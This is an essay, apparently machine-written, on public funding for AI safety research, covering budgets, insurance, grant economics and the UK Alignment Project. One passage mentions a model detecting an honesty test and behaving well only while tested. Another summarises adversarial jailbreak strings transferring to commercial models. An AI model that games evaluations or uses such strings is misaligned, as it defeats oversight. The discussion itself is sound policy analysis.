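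The research budget might be small. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $200 million a year, and the insurer would have to keep much of that for claims. A mutual would probably charge less, leaving less for research.

When courts judge a company against normal industry practice, a monopoly insurer can limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Research that raised the standard would expose the insurer's customers to more lawsuits. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

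Trout still calls public grants "essential" because an insurer cares about the products it insures. It would have reason to fund better tests of existing models for dangerous abilities, but little reason to fund a speculative new kind of AI system that none of its customers sells, even if that system might one day be much safer. Trout also accepts that effective private regulation could leave the state with less reason to build its own expertise. An insurance scheme could therefore lead governments to neglect research, much as a research programme can lead them to neglect lawmaking.

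### Whether officials choose well

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, made a general case against state funding of science in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996). Britain led the industrial revolution with very little public money for science, while France, where the state paid for more, lagged behind. Kealey argues that public funding reduces private funding by more than the amount the state puts in. He also rejects the idea that companies can copy research almost for free. A firm needs its own active scientists to understand others' discoveries, so it has a reason to do research even when its rivals will learn from the results.

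Japan's Fifth Generation project is a good example for Kealey's side. The Japanese government began it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers around logical reasoning. The computer industry moved instead to cheaper general-purpose machines, and the later breakthroughs in AI came from neural networks. Private donors have sometimes had better judgement. The American foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding research on the risks of advanced AI several years before Britain set up its institute.

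Kealey's reasoning works best for research that leads to something a company can sell. A battery maker that hires scientists to understand a rival's invention can recover their salaries by selling better batteries. Trout points out that an AI developer that learns how to prevent a rare catastrophe has little to show its customers. Donors can pay for some of this work, but a field with only one or two large donors neglects what those donors overlook. A company that chooses its own safety research can also avoid questions whose answers might delay a launch.

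Even if officials choose projects badly, governments could fund research in ways that require officials to make fewer choices. A tax credit for companies' safety research would let each company decide what to study. But officials would then have to make a much bigger decision about how to define safety research, and companies would try to fit ordinary product improvements into the definition. A prize avoids this problem only if the organisers can describe success precisely in advance.

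### Institutions and resilience

Most of the protection from AI's harms may also have to come from outside research on AI models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities improve, which would limit how fast its effects arrive. They think many AI chief executives ignore these bottlenecks, as do critics who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. They also disagree with people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

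Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether computer simulations could make drug testing faster, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on every model being well behaved. For example, a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Alignment is only one defence, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, "the most neglected component today". This is more a different view of what public money should buy than an objection to public funding. On this view, the British package of October 2026 looks better than it does when judged by its alignment grants, since most of its money for protection goes to defence against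 disease and cyberattacks.

Money alone can't reform an institution. A research team can work out when a simulated drug trial is reliable enough to replace a real one, but the regulator still has to accept the simulated trial, and may need a new law to do so.

### Why rules need knowledge

Supporters of public research have a good argument against putting rules first: a regulator can't require a safety method that nobody has invented. Acid rain was an easier problem. By the 1980s power companies could already burn low-sulphur coal or fit scrubbers to their chimneys, so the government could have set a limit without waiting for more research. AI developers have no comparable way to prevent deception. If a law required them to make sure that their models never deceived anyone, they wouldn't know how to comply, and inspectors wouldn't know whether they had.

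A strict law can sometimes force companies to invent a way to comply. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, a standard no car on sale could meet. The carmakers won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The companies did much of the work because the law left them little choice. But inspectors could measure exhaust emissions, and they have no equally good measure for AI. If a law set a target for honesty, a developer might meet it with a model that detected the test and behaved honestly only during it.

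A government could instead ban the release of a frontier model until its developer shows that it is safe. The developer would then have to find a way to show this, and a long delay may be justified if the danger is extinction. But someone has to judge the developer's evidence, and if only the industry's own staff understand it, the ban is little more than self-regulation.

Research on measurement would help regulators most, specifically tests that a model can't recognise as tests and ways to check its internal workings for signs of deception. Companies have mixed feelings about paying for a test that could stop their own launch. A government that wants strict rules in five years has good reason to fund these tests now, and it could also pass a law now setting the consequences for models that fail them.

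## How public safety funding compares with private AI spending

Governments spend far less on AI safety than companies spend on AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded public body of its kind, had a planned budget of £60 million for the year that began in April 2026. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in three months of that year. The size of the gap depends on what one counts, and the gap hurts some kinds of research much more than others.

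### Why the figures are hard to compare

Agencies don't all define AI research the same way. The US government's $2.8 billion request for fiscal year 2026 combines two amounts that the National Science and Technology Council reports separately. Projects mainly about AI make up $1.83 billion. The other $0.99 billion is for work in fields such as robotics and data analysis that partly involves AI, and more than half of it is for the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. A project that uses machine learning to sort patient records can therefore count toward the AI total while adding little to knowledge about AI.

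Safety funding is even harder to find. The council names the security and resilience of AI systems as one of six focus areas for AI research, which includes work on interpreting and controlling AI. But its budget tables divide the money by agency and broad field, not by focus area. The closest figure is $65.6 million for cybersecurity research that also involves AI, which could mean protecting AI systems or using AI to protect other systems. The contents list of the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) has a heading for AI but none for AI safety. Finding the foundation's safety total may require going through its grants one by one.

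The amount also changes between the president's request and the money researchers receive. Congress enacts its own figure, which agencies then spend over months or years. For example, the 2026 request included $47.8 million for AI research at NIST, the federal standards agency, or $54.1 million counting projects that only partly involve AI. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That minimum is 15% above the first figure and 2% above the second. Even the amounts that the council labels "actual" show what Congress allowed agencies to commit, not what they paid out.

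Mixing these budget stages can create a false trend. The apparent one-third drop in federal AI research funding between 2025 and 2026 comes from comparing an estimate based on enacted budgets ($4.2 billion) with a request ($2.8 billion) from an administration whose proposed science cuts Congress largely rejected.

British departments can also spend less than they planned. The National Audit Office (2025) found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funded the AI Security Institute, spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. DSIT (2025) described its published research budgets up to 2030 as a guide, because it might move money between years or take it from programmes that underspend.

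Multi-year totals make annual budgets look larger than they are. In October 2025 the UK government announced £240 million for the institute over four years, which a footnote in DSIT's plans describes as funding to maintain current operations. That is £60 million a year, a 9% cut before inflation from the £66 million that DSIT (2025) had planned for 2025/26.

Announced totals also combine cash with credits. The Cabinet Office described Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab as "backed by up to £300mn", two thirds of which is credits, model access and technical support from companies. If £1 of this support cost the companies 50p to supply, and the lab used half of what they offered, the £200 million would cost them £50 million.

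Adding the AI Security Institute's grant schemes to its budget can inflate the total for public safety funding by counting the same money twice. It is also easy to miss DSIT's spending on the AI Research Resource, a public computing network that safety researchers may also use, because it is inside a £2.8 billion line for UKRI, Britain's main research funder.

### What governments set aside for safety

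The table lists programmes that governments set up wholly or largely for AI safety and security. The amounts for Canada, the European Union, Singapore and the original US institute come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | Planned |
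| UK AI Security Institute | £240m | Four years from 2026/27 | Planned |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra money | £120m | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, UK) | £59m | Several years from 2024 | Planned |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10m | 2024/25 | Enacted |
| CAISI, its successor | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
| CAISI, House bill | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved by committee, not law |
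| CAISI, amendment to that bill | $100m a year | As in the bill | Withdrawn |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US National Science Foundation) | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | 2023–2024 | Announced |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Budgeted |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | Initial budget | Moved from existing budgets |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | S$50m | From 2022 | Set-up grant |

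None of these amounts is a record of money spent, and some cover much more than safety research. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, so part of its budget pays for lawyers and administrators. Singapore's centre began with a wider brief on trust in digital technology and later became the country's AI safety institute. The two programmes that mainly fund outside researchers are narrower. Safeguarded AI funds research on proving mathematically that an AI system will behave safely, and the National Science Foundation's programme paid for work on systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions.

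CAISI, the American testing centre, has very little money given that the United States has most of the leading AI companies. Congress capped its fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, so NIST could give it less, whereas the $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole is a minimum. The cap is no higher than what the centre's predecessor received in 2024/25, although models have become far more capable since then.

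The bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want a dispute over the figure to delay the bill.

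Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. The limit may matter as much as the budget. A centre with $100 million and too few specialists could buy computers and hire contractors, but it would have trouble judging the contractors' work.

An annual total requires some guesses. If the AI Security Institute spreads its extra £120 million evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year. That is about $134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted the £120 million to $161 million. CAISI adds $10 million, Canada's institute about $7 million, and Safeguarded AI perhaps $20 million if it lasts four years. That comes to roughly $170 million a year for the three countries, not counting safety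 projects inside general research budgets.

Those uncounted projects could be substantial, especially in the United States, where the military and the National Science Foundation fund relevant work. Still, CAISI's ceiling is less than 0.4% of the 2026 request for AI research. Uncounted safety grants would have to be very large in total to raise that share to the third that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed.

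### What companies and donors spend

Anthropic's stock market filing makes it easier to compare public budgets with the finances of at least one frontier company. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still made an operating loss.

Anthropic's commitments to future spending are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, plus an estimated $150–175 billion in further computing payments, which brings the total to more than $1 trillion. But these are long-term obligations, so comparing them with one year of a public budget would be very misleading. Anthropic will also use much of the computing to answer customers' questions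 rather than to train or study new models.

Spending on research computing is a more useful figure than total sales, because a public researcher who wants to repeat a company's experiments has to compete with that spending. Companies rarely publish it, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments and other research rather than on the final training of the models it released.

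Companies disclose even less about their safety spending, and no frontier developer seems to publish an annual total for its safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI over the next four years, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Grants to outside researchers are easier to trace. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of just over $10 million for safety research, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants of its own.

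One can guess at a company's safety payroll from the size of its teams. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had perhaps a combined 20 to 80 people working on the risks of advanced AI. If each cost $400,000 to $600,000 a year, including overheads, the three companies spent between $11 million and $44 million on them. This estimate excludes computing, and the teams are much larger now.

Donors give amounts closer to those in the table. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. Together they gave more than seven times CAISI's ceiling for 2026. Annual totals vary because donors often record a long grant in the year they award it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy recorded an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre that covered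 five years.

Philanthropic funding could soon far exceed public funding. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to health research and to resilience against AI's risks. One per cent of that would exceed the rough total of $170 million a year given above. But the foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so its grants are a poor substitute for public money when the research might hurt OpenAI's sales.

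### Revenue and safety spending as yardsticks

The usual way to show how little governments spend is to divide a company's revenue by a public budget. For Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, the calculation runs as follows:

- The institute's annual budget is £60m + (£120m ÷ 3) = £100m, or about $134m.
- Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate is $16.956bn × 4 = $67.8bn.
- The ratio is $67.8bn ÷ $134m, or about 500.

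At that rate, Anthropic takes in the institute's annual budget in less than 18 hours. The ratio depends on how quickly the institute spends its extra £120 million. It would be about 280 for that year if the institute spent all the money in one year, and about 560 if it spread the money over the four years of its settlement. For CAISI, with $10 million, the ratio is nearly 6,800.

The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to the institute's budget is a poor measure of safety research. Revenue is what customers pay for AI, and the company needs most of it to run models for them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If the institute's budget had stayed the same, the ratio would also have grown twelvefold, even if both organisations had kept the same researchers working on the same questions. A price war that halved Anthropic's revenue would halve the ratio without improving safety.

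It makes more sense to compare the institute's budget with what Anthropic spends on safety research. If Anthropic spends 1% of its revenue on that research, the total is about $680 million a year, or five times as much as the institute spends. If it spends 0.2%, the two spend the same. The public doesn't know which percentage is closer to the truth.

Staff costs suggest that the gap in safety spending is far smaller than 500 to one. At $600,000 a person, the institute's whole budget of $134 million would pay for about 220 researchers. A company with 500 safety researchers would spend $300 million on them, a little over twice as much. Computing could widen the gap, because a company can give its safety team time on machines that no public body could afford.

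This measure also has a weakness, since companies can count product improvements as safety work. Governments could ask frontier developers to report safety staff, computing and outside grants separately, using common definitions. Such reporting would cost little and show public funders which topics the companies already cover.

### When a small budget is enough

Companies' revenue matters least to public research on questions that companies have no reason to study. A developer gains little from testing its own and its rivals' models by the same method and publishing a result in which it comes last, or from finding a way for governments to check that it has kept its training runs below an agreed limit. A public team working on such questions doesn't need to outspend anyone. For example, if ten biologists with security clearance can find out whether a model helps people make weapons, their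 test will be just as good if Anthropic's revenue doubles.

The AI Security Institute has done a good deal with its budget. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff, tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. The institute also created Inspect, open-source software for testing AI models. A public good like this doesn't have to cost more as the industry grows.

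Early-stage ideas are another good use of small sums. The institute's Challenge Fund had £5 million to give in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects, which might each employ a researcher for a year or two. Most may produce nothing useful, but if one in 25 produced a method worth £10 million to the people it protects, the fund would be worth twice its cost. The institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million from several funders, takes a similar approach.

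Research on small models can sometimes reveal a problem in the largest ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make a model obey harmful requests. They used open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, small enough for a university's computers. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internal workings the researchers couldn't see. GPT-3.5 complied with up to 88% of harmful requests, but Claude 2 with only about 2%. Cheap experiments can therefore expose a weakness across much of the industry, though someone still has to test each large model.

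Company revenue affects small projects indirectly, because a £200,000 grant buys less of a good engineer's time whenever a frontier company raises salaries. Governments can reduce this effect by funding topics that need biologists or lawyers more than machine learning engineers.

### Where a small budget fails

Some experiments can't be run at all below a minimum budget. The proposal for miniature versions of frontier models, described earlier, implies that training one frontier model costs about $93 million. Testing which of two sets of training data makes such a model less likely to deceive people takes at least two training runs, which would cost about $186 million. This is more than the AI Security Institute would have for a year, even with its extra money. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about a ninth of one run.

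Public supercomputers don't close this gap. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, each of which can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second when training a model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Isambard-AI could do that in three and a half months if nobody else used it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take Isambard-AI more than seven years, and the model would be obsolete long before training finished.

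Researchers can often avoid training a model from scratch. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and anyone with enough chips can retrain them on new examples or examine their internal calculations. Using an existing model is far cheaper, and it works well for studying how a finished model behaves or how to correct it. It works less well for finding out where a behaviour came from, because the researchers didn't control the original training. Small models help answer that question only if they show the same behaviour.

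Testing is also getting more expensive. Having a chatbot answer one question costs almost nothing, but running an agent for days takes a lot of computing power, and researchers have to repeat each test many times to find rare failures. A testing budget that was adequate in 2024 may cover fewer and fewer of the most important cases.

For experiments at the largest scale, governments have to pool their money, buy far more computing power, or get a company to run experiments that outside researchers design. The last option is the cheapest, but it depends on the company's cooperation or a law that requires it. Small grants won't work. The AI Security Institute's £60 million would fund 300 projects at £200,000 each, and none of them could train a frontier model.

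## Whether grants bring new researchers and new work into AI safety

Even a small grant can pay a mathematician to spend a year or two on AI safety. How much the grant adds to the field depends on whether the mathematician would otherwise have stayed in number theory or done the same safety work with a charity's money.

There seems to be no good measurement of how much AI safety grants add to what would have happened without them. Economists have measured this effect for medical and military research, where governments have funded thousands of projects and kept records of who applied.

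### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes holds grant competitions for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions, which each offered roughly $2–3 million, to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. Myers examined how the decision to apply depended on the sum on offer and on how close a scientist's earlier papers were to the topic. If scientists ignore a well-funded topic slightly outside their field and apply for a smaller sum within it, it must take a lot of money to make them change topic.

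Closeness mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted the abstract of an early version of the study, which estimated that a change of one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

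One standard deviation is a small change. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. A DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, though most outsiders would see it as the same kind of work. Scientists resist even a change this small, partly because they have spent years learning one subject and partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000.

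Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) gives a price of about $4 million for a larger change of 30%, which is common in the data. That is more than any of the NIH's usual grants pay. The price is an expected value, so a one-in-four chance of winning $4 million counts as $1 million.

Myers also checked whether the winners did what the NIH wanted, by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

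The published paper found that targeted grants attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

I expect that drawing researchers into AI safety takes less money than these figures, at least for theoretical work, though nobody has estimated the amount. A game theorist who starts studying how AI agents bargain with one another has no laboratory to re-equip. AI researchers also seem to change topic more easily than virologists, judging by how many moved to language models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The figures would otherwise be discouraging, because the Alignment Project, the UK-led fund for outside researchers, has paid at most £1 million (about $1.3 million) per project.

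Closeness probably matters in AI safety too, so a funder will get more for its money from people whose skills already nearly fit a safety problem than from people who would have to start again. It could also pay researchers to change fields. Myers knew of no grant meant only to let scientists refocus their laboratories, since funders almost always expect papers. A safety fund could offer a statistician a year's salary to learn the field and judge the result by what the statistician works on three years later.

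### Whether public money replaces private research

A grant can bring in new work and still crowd out private research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) looked for crowding out in medicine in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. The NIH gives more money to promising fields, where companies would have invested anyway, so a simple comparison would credit the NIH with discoveries that would have happened without its funding.

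Azoulay and colleagues used luck in NIH funding to separate the effect of grants from the promise of the research area. The NIH scores applications and funds them in order until the money runs out, so an application just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below it. If a research area has ten applications close to the cutoff, five will be funded on average. If seven are, the area has received two more grants than expected, for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is. The researchers added up this unexpected funding for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year, then counted the patents that companies later took out.

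An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents, counting all company patents in related areas, including those that don't cite NIH research. If public money had merely replaced private money, the total wouldn't have risen. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to study.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to a little over five patents. Comparisons that don't rely on windfalls gave 3.2 to 3.6 patents with a smaller margin of error, but those figures are more likely to be inflated by the NIH picking fields that were about to do well. Patents also don't necessarily lead to treatments. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

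Two features of the study limit how far it applies to AI safety. Patents would be a poor measure of safety research, because a better test for deception is more likely to appear as a paper or free software. The windfalls also went to areas where scientists had already applied for grants, so the estimate leaves out the people a young field needs most, those who enter it because they expect funding.

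In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied how government research funding affects companies' own research spending, using data on industries across the OECD countries and on individual firms in France. They relied on changes in defence research budgets, which governments often raise or cut for military reasons rather than because an industry is doing well. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research there rose by 5% to 6%. The increase also led companies in the same industry in other countries to do more research.

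This is good evidence against Kealey's argument that public research always displaces private research. But it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to AI. A 10% increase in the US request for AI research would be $280 million. A 5% increase in what AI companies spend on research would probably be several times as much, and it is hard to believe that the first would cause the second. A company that does defence research can also hope to sell weapons to the government later, whereas a company that does safety research usually has no such customer.

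Even if public grants did lead AI companies to spend more, the companies could spend the extra money on capability research. Moretti and colleagues measured total private research spending, but the managers of a safety fund need to know how much of any increase would go to safety research.

### Open calls and narrow calls

A funder also has to decide how precisely to specify what it wants. The US Air Force used to ask small firms for very specific technologies. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* quotes one call for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need.

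*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, also by looking at applicants on either side of the cutoff for an award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chances. The averages follow from the percentages the paper reports.

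| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a narrow award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | About 17% | +11.4 points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | About 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | Not stated | No effect | More likely |

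Narrow awards mainly helped firms win more awards. Howell and colleagues found that open awards also worked for firms that had previously applied to narrow competitions, so the younger firms that open calls attracted from places like Silicon Valley don't seem to fully explain the difference. Narrow awards did lead to more patenting when the topic was less specific. Their explanation is that firms know about useful technologies that the military has never heard of, and can propose them in an open call.

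If officials who fund AI safety ask only for improvements to a named technique, they will mostly hear from people who already work on it. An economist who thinks about the problem differently has no reason to apply.

The Air Force, however, was happy for firms to adapt products they were already developing for other customers. A safety fund that did this would pay for a lot of existing work with a new description. Investors could also see from an open award that a huge customer might place orders later, which helps to explain the effect on venture capital. A professor who wins a safety grant rarely gets that advantage.

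The sensible compromise is probably to describe the problem in detail and leave the method open. For example, a funder could ask for ways to estimate how often a model will do something it never did in testing, and let statisticians, physicists and computer scientists propose their own methods.

### Salaries, computers and supervisors

Grants can bring in new researchers only if suitable people are available. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that US government research spending raised scientists' wages, especially in fields close to defence. The number of scientists changes slowly, so part of any budget increase goes to higher pay for the same people. Goolsbee estimated that studies that leave this out could overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50%.

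This problem is likely to be worse in AI safety because frontier companies want many of the same people. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000 ($600,000). At company salaries, that might pay for one researcher for a year, though a university could employ several junior researchers for that amount. The fund is therefore likely to do best with people who don't have an offer from a frontier company, or don't want one.

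Some researchers trained on public grants will later leave for companies, but that doesn't necessarily waste the money. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists who trained on NIH money and then took industry jobs may be one reason company patents rose. A former grantee at Anthropic may still make models safer. But the grant has failed if its purpose was to have more people who can criticise Anthropic from outside.

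Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to Myers's expensive laboratory equipment. A salary alone doesn't enable a typical academic with four GPUs to switch to experiments on large models. A grant that includes computing removes this obstacle until the credits run out, when the researcher may have to go back to the old topic.

The effect of the field's youth is harder to judge. With few established programmes, a grant is more likely to pay for something that nobody else would have funded. Newcomers also have less to catch up on. But they need people who can tell them which ideas have already failed, and a young field has few of these people.

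*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral applicants who try to change discipline are at a disadvantage even before they have a reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work, which is a reason not to assume that outsiders bring brilliant ideas. The findings also suggest that a safety fund should pay for experienced advisers as well as newcomers, although advice may help a professor less than a student.

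### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the best current test of whether a government can bring people into safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from public, philanthropic and company funders, including Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA, which also runs Safeguarded AI.

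By February 2026 the fund had £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and funded 60, or roughly one in 13 of all applications. The grant recipients came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

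Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whether they worked at a university, a start-up or a non-profit, or independently. UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out the steps:

1. Applicants sent in a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025. AISI judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it.
2. Each shortlisted applicant got a "research sponsor", an adviser who helped to improve the proposal over four weeks.
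3. A panel that didn't include the applicant's sponsor assessed the full application. Each funder could also score it by its own criteria.
4. Successful applicants signed a funding agreement and started work, with regular reports on agreed milestones.

The timetable allowed only one week for judging more than 800 expressions of interest. Reviewers in a hurry may rely on familiar names, and one of the criteria was the team's track record. Both would favour established safety researchers over the newcomers the fund hoped to attract. The four weeks of help favour newcomers, who have more to gain from an adviser than people who have worked on alignment for years.

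The payment rules may also discourage some newcomers. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a grantee has reported on a milestone. A university can easily wait for the money, but an independent researcher may have no other income. AISI can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that grantees could also get cloud computing, advice from AISI's researchers and introductions to private investors. AISI expected most projects to last six months to two years, with one year as the default. Myers found that the effect of NIH grants faded within five years, so researchers who get a single year of funding may well write a paper or two on alignment and then return to their old subjects.

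AISI described three of the projects when it announced the winners. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. Their team will apply this work to AI, including what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget. This is close to ideal in Myers's terms, because the researchers are prominent in another field and can use methods they already know.

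Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the process that adjusts a model during training. Current methods can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Before the grant, Silverstein and a colleague had developed a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The new work is to test it on larger models and see whether it can steer training towards safer results.

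The other example, LawZero, is a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors and was already working on Scientist AI before the grant. The grant didn't bring Bengio into AI safety, but it may have sped up the work or paid for a part that LawZero couldn't otherwise afford.

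### The Canadian projects

The Canadian research organisation CIFAR chose four projects to fund as Canada's share of the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each gets C$165,000 for one year, plus computing and expert advice, and may get a second year.

- Zhijing Jin (University of Toronto) will use game theory to look for guarantees about how several AI agents behave together.
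- Linglong Kong (University of Alberta) will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave after release.
- Yonatan Kahn (University of Toronto) will use simulated data from particle physics, where the right answers are known, to test theories of how AI systems learn.
- Bei Jiang (University of Alberta) will adapt statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a model fails.

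Jiang's project is a good example of how well statistical skills can transfer to AI safety. If a model does something dangerous once in a million answers, a tester who checks 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but a company with a hundred million users would see it every day. Statisticians have methods for estimating such small probabilities, and Jiang argues that people who test language models don't use these methods enough.

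Jin, Kong and Jiang already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research posts under Canada's national AI strategy. Canada was therefore already funding their AI research, and the new money can at most have changed what they study or how much of it they do. Kahn looks more like a newcomer from another field. All four projects together cost C$660,000 a year, so the C$1 million CIFAR has committed would not cover a second year of all four, which would bring the total to C$1.32 million.

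### Company money and independence

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. The announcement didn't include amounts for Microsoft, which joined at the same time, or Anthropic, which had backed the project since its launch.

OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects, and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that get a grant. If that is right, the contribution paid for projects that the fund couldn't otherwise have supported. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's money for about 12 more, though some of those 12 might have found money elsewhere.

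The fund has some protection against pressure from its donors. OpenAI is one of many donors, so the fund could continue without it. A panel scores the full applications, and the grants that AISI pays for itself use a standard agreement that applicants can't negotiate. The fund is in a stronger position than a university that depends on one company for its computing.

This protection has gaps, though. Because each funder may score applications by its own criteria, a company could support only the projects it likes without breaking any rule. Other funders may also set different terms from AISI's. If a grantee found that a common training method makes models better at hiding mistakes, it would matter a great deal whether the grantee's contract was with the British government or with a company that uses that method. The fund could close most of these gaps by pooling all donations, using the same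 agreement for everyone, and publishing who paid for each project.

It should also explain how it handles conflicts of interest among its advisers. Bengio sits on the expert advisory board, which UK AISI says guides the project's direction and research focus, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and setting a fund's focus is different from choosing its winners. But an unsuccessful applicant might reasonably want to know whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

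### What 800 applications show

The number of applications shows that many researchers want money for alignment research. If the 800 applicants had asked for as much on average as the winners received, their requests would have totalled about £360 million. The fund could therefore have been several times larger without running out of applicants to consider.

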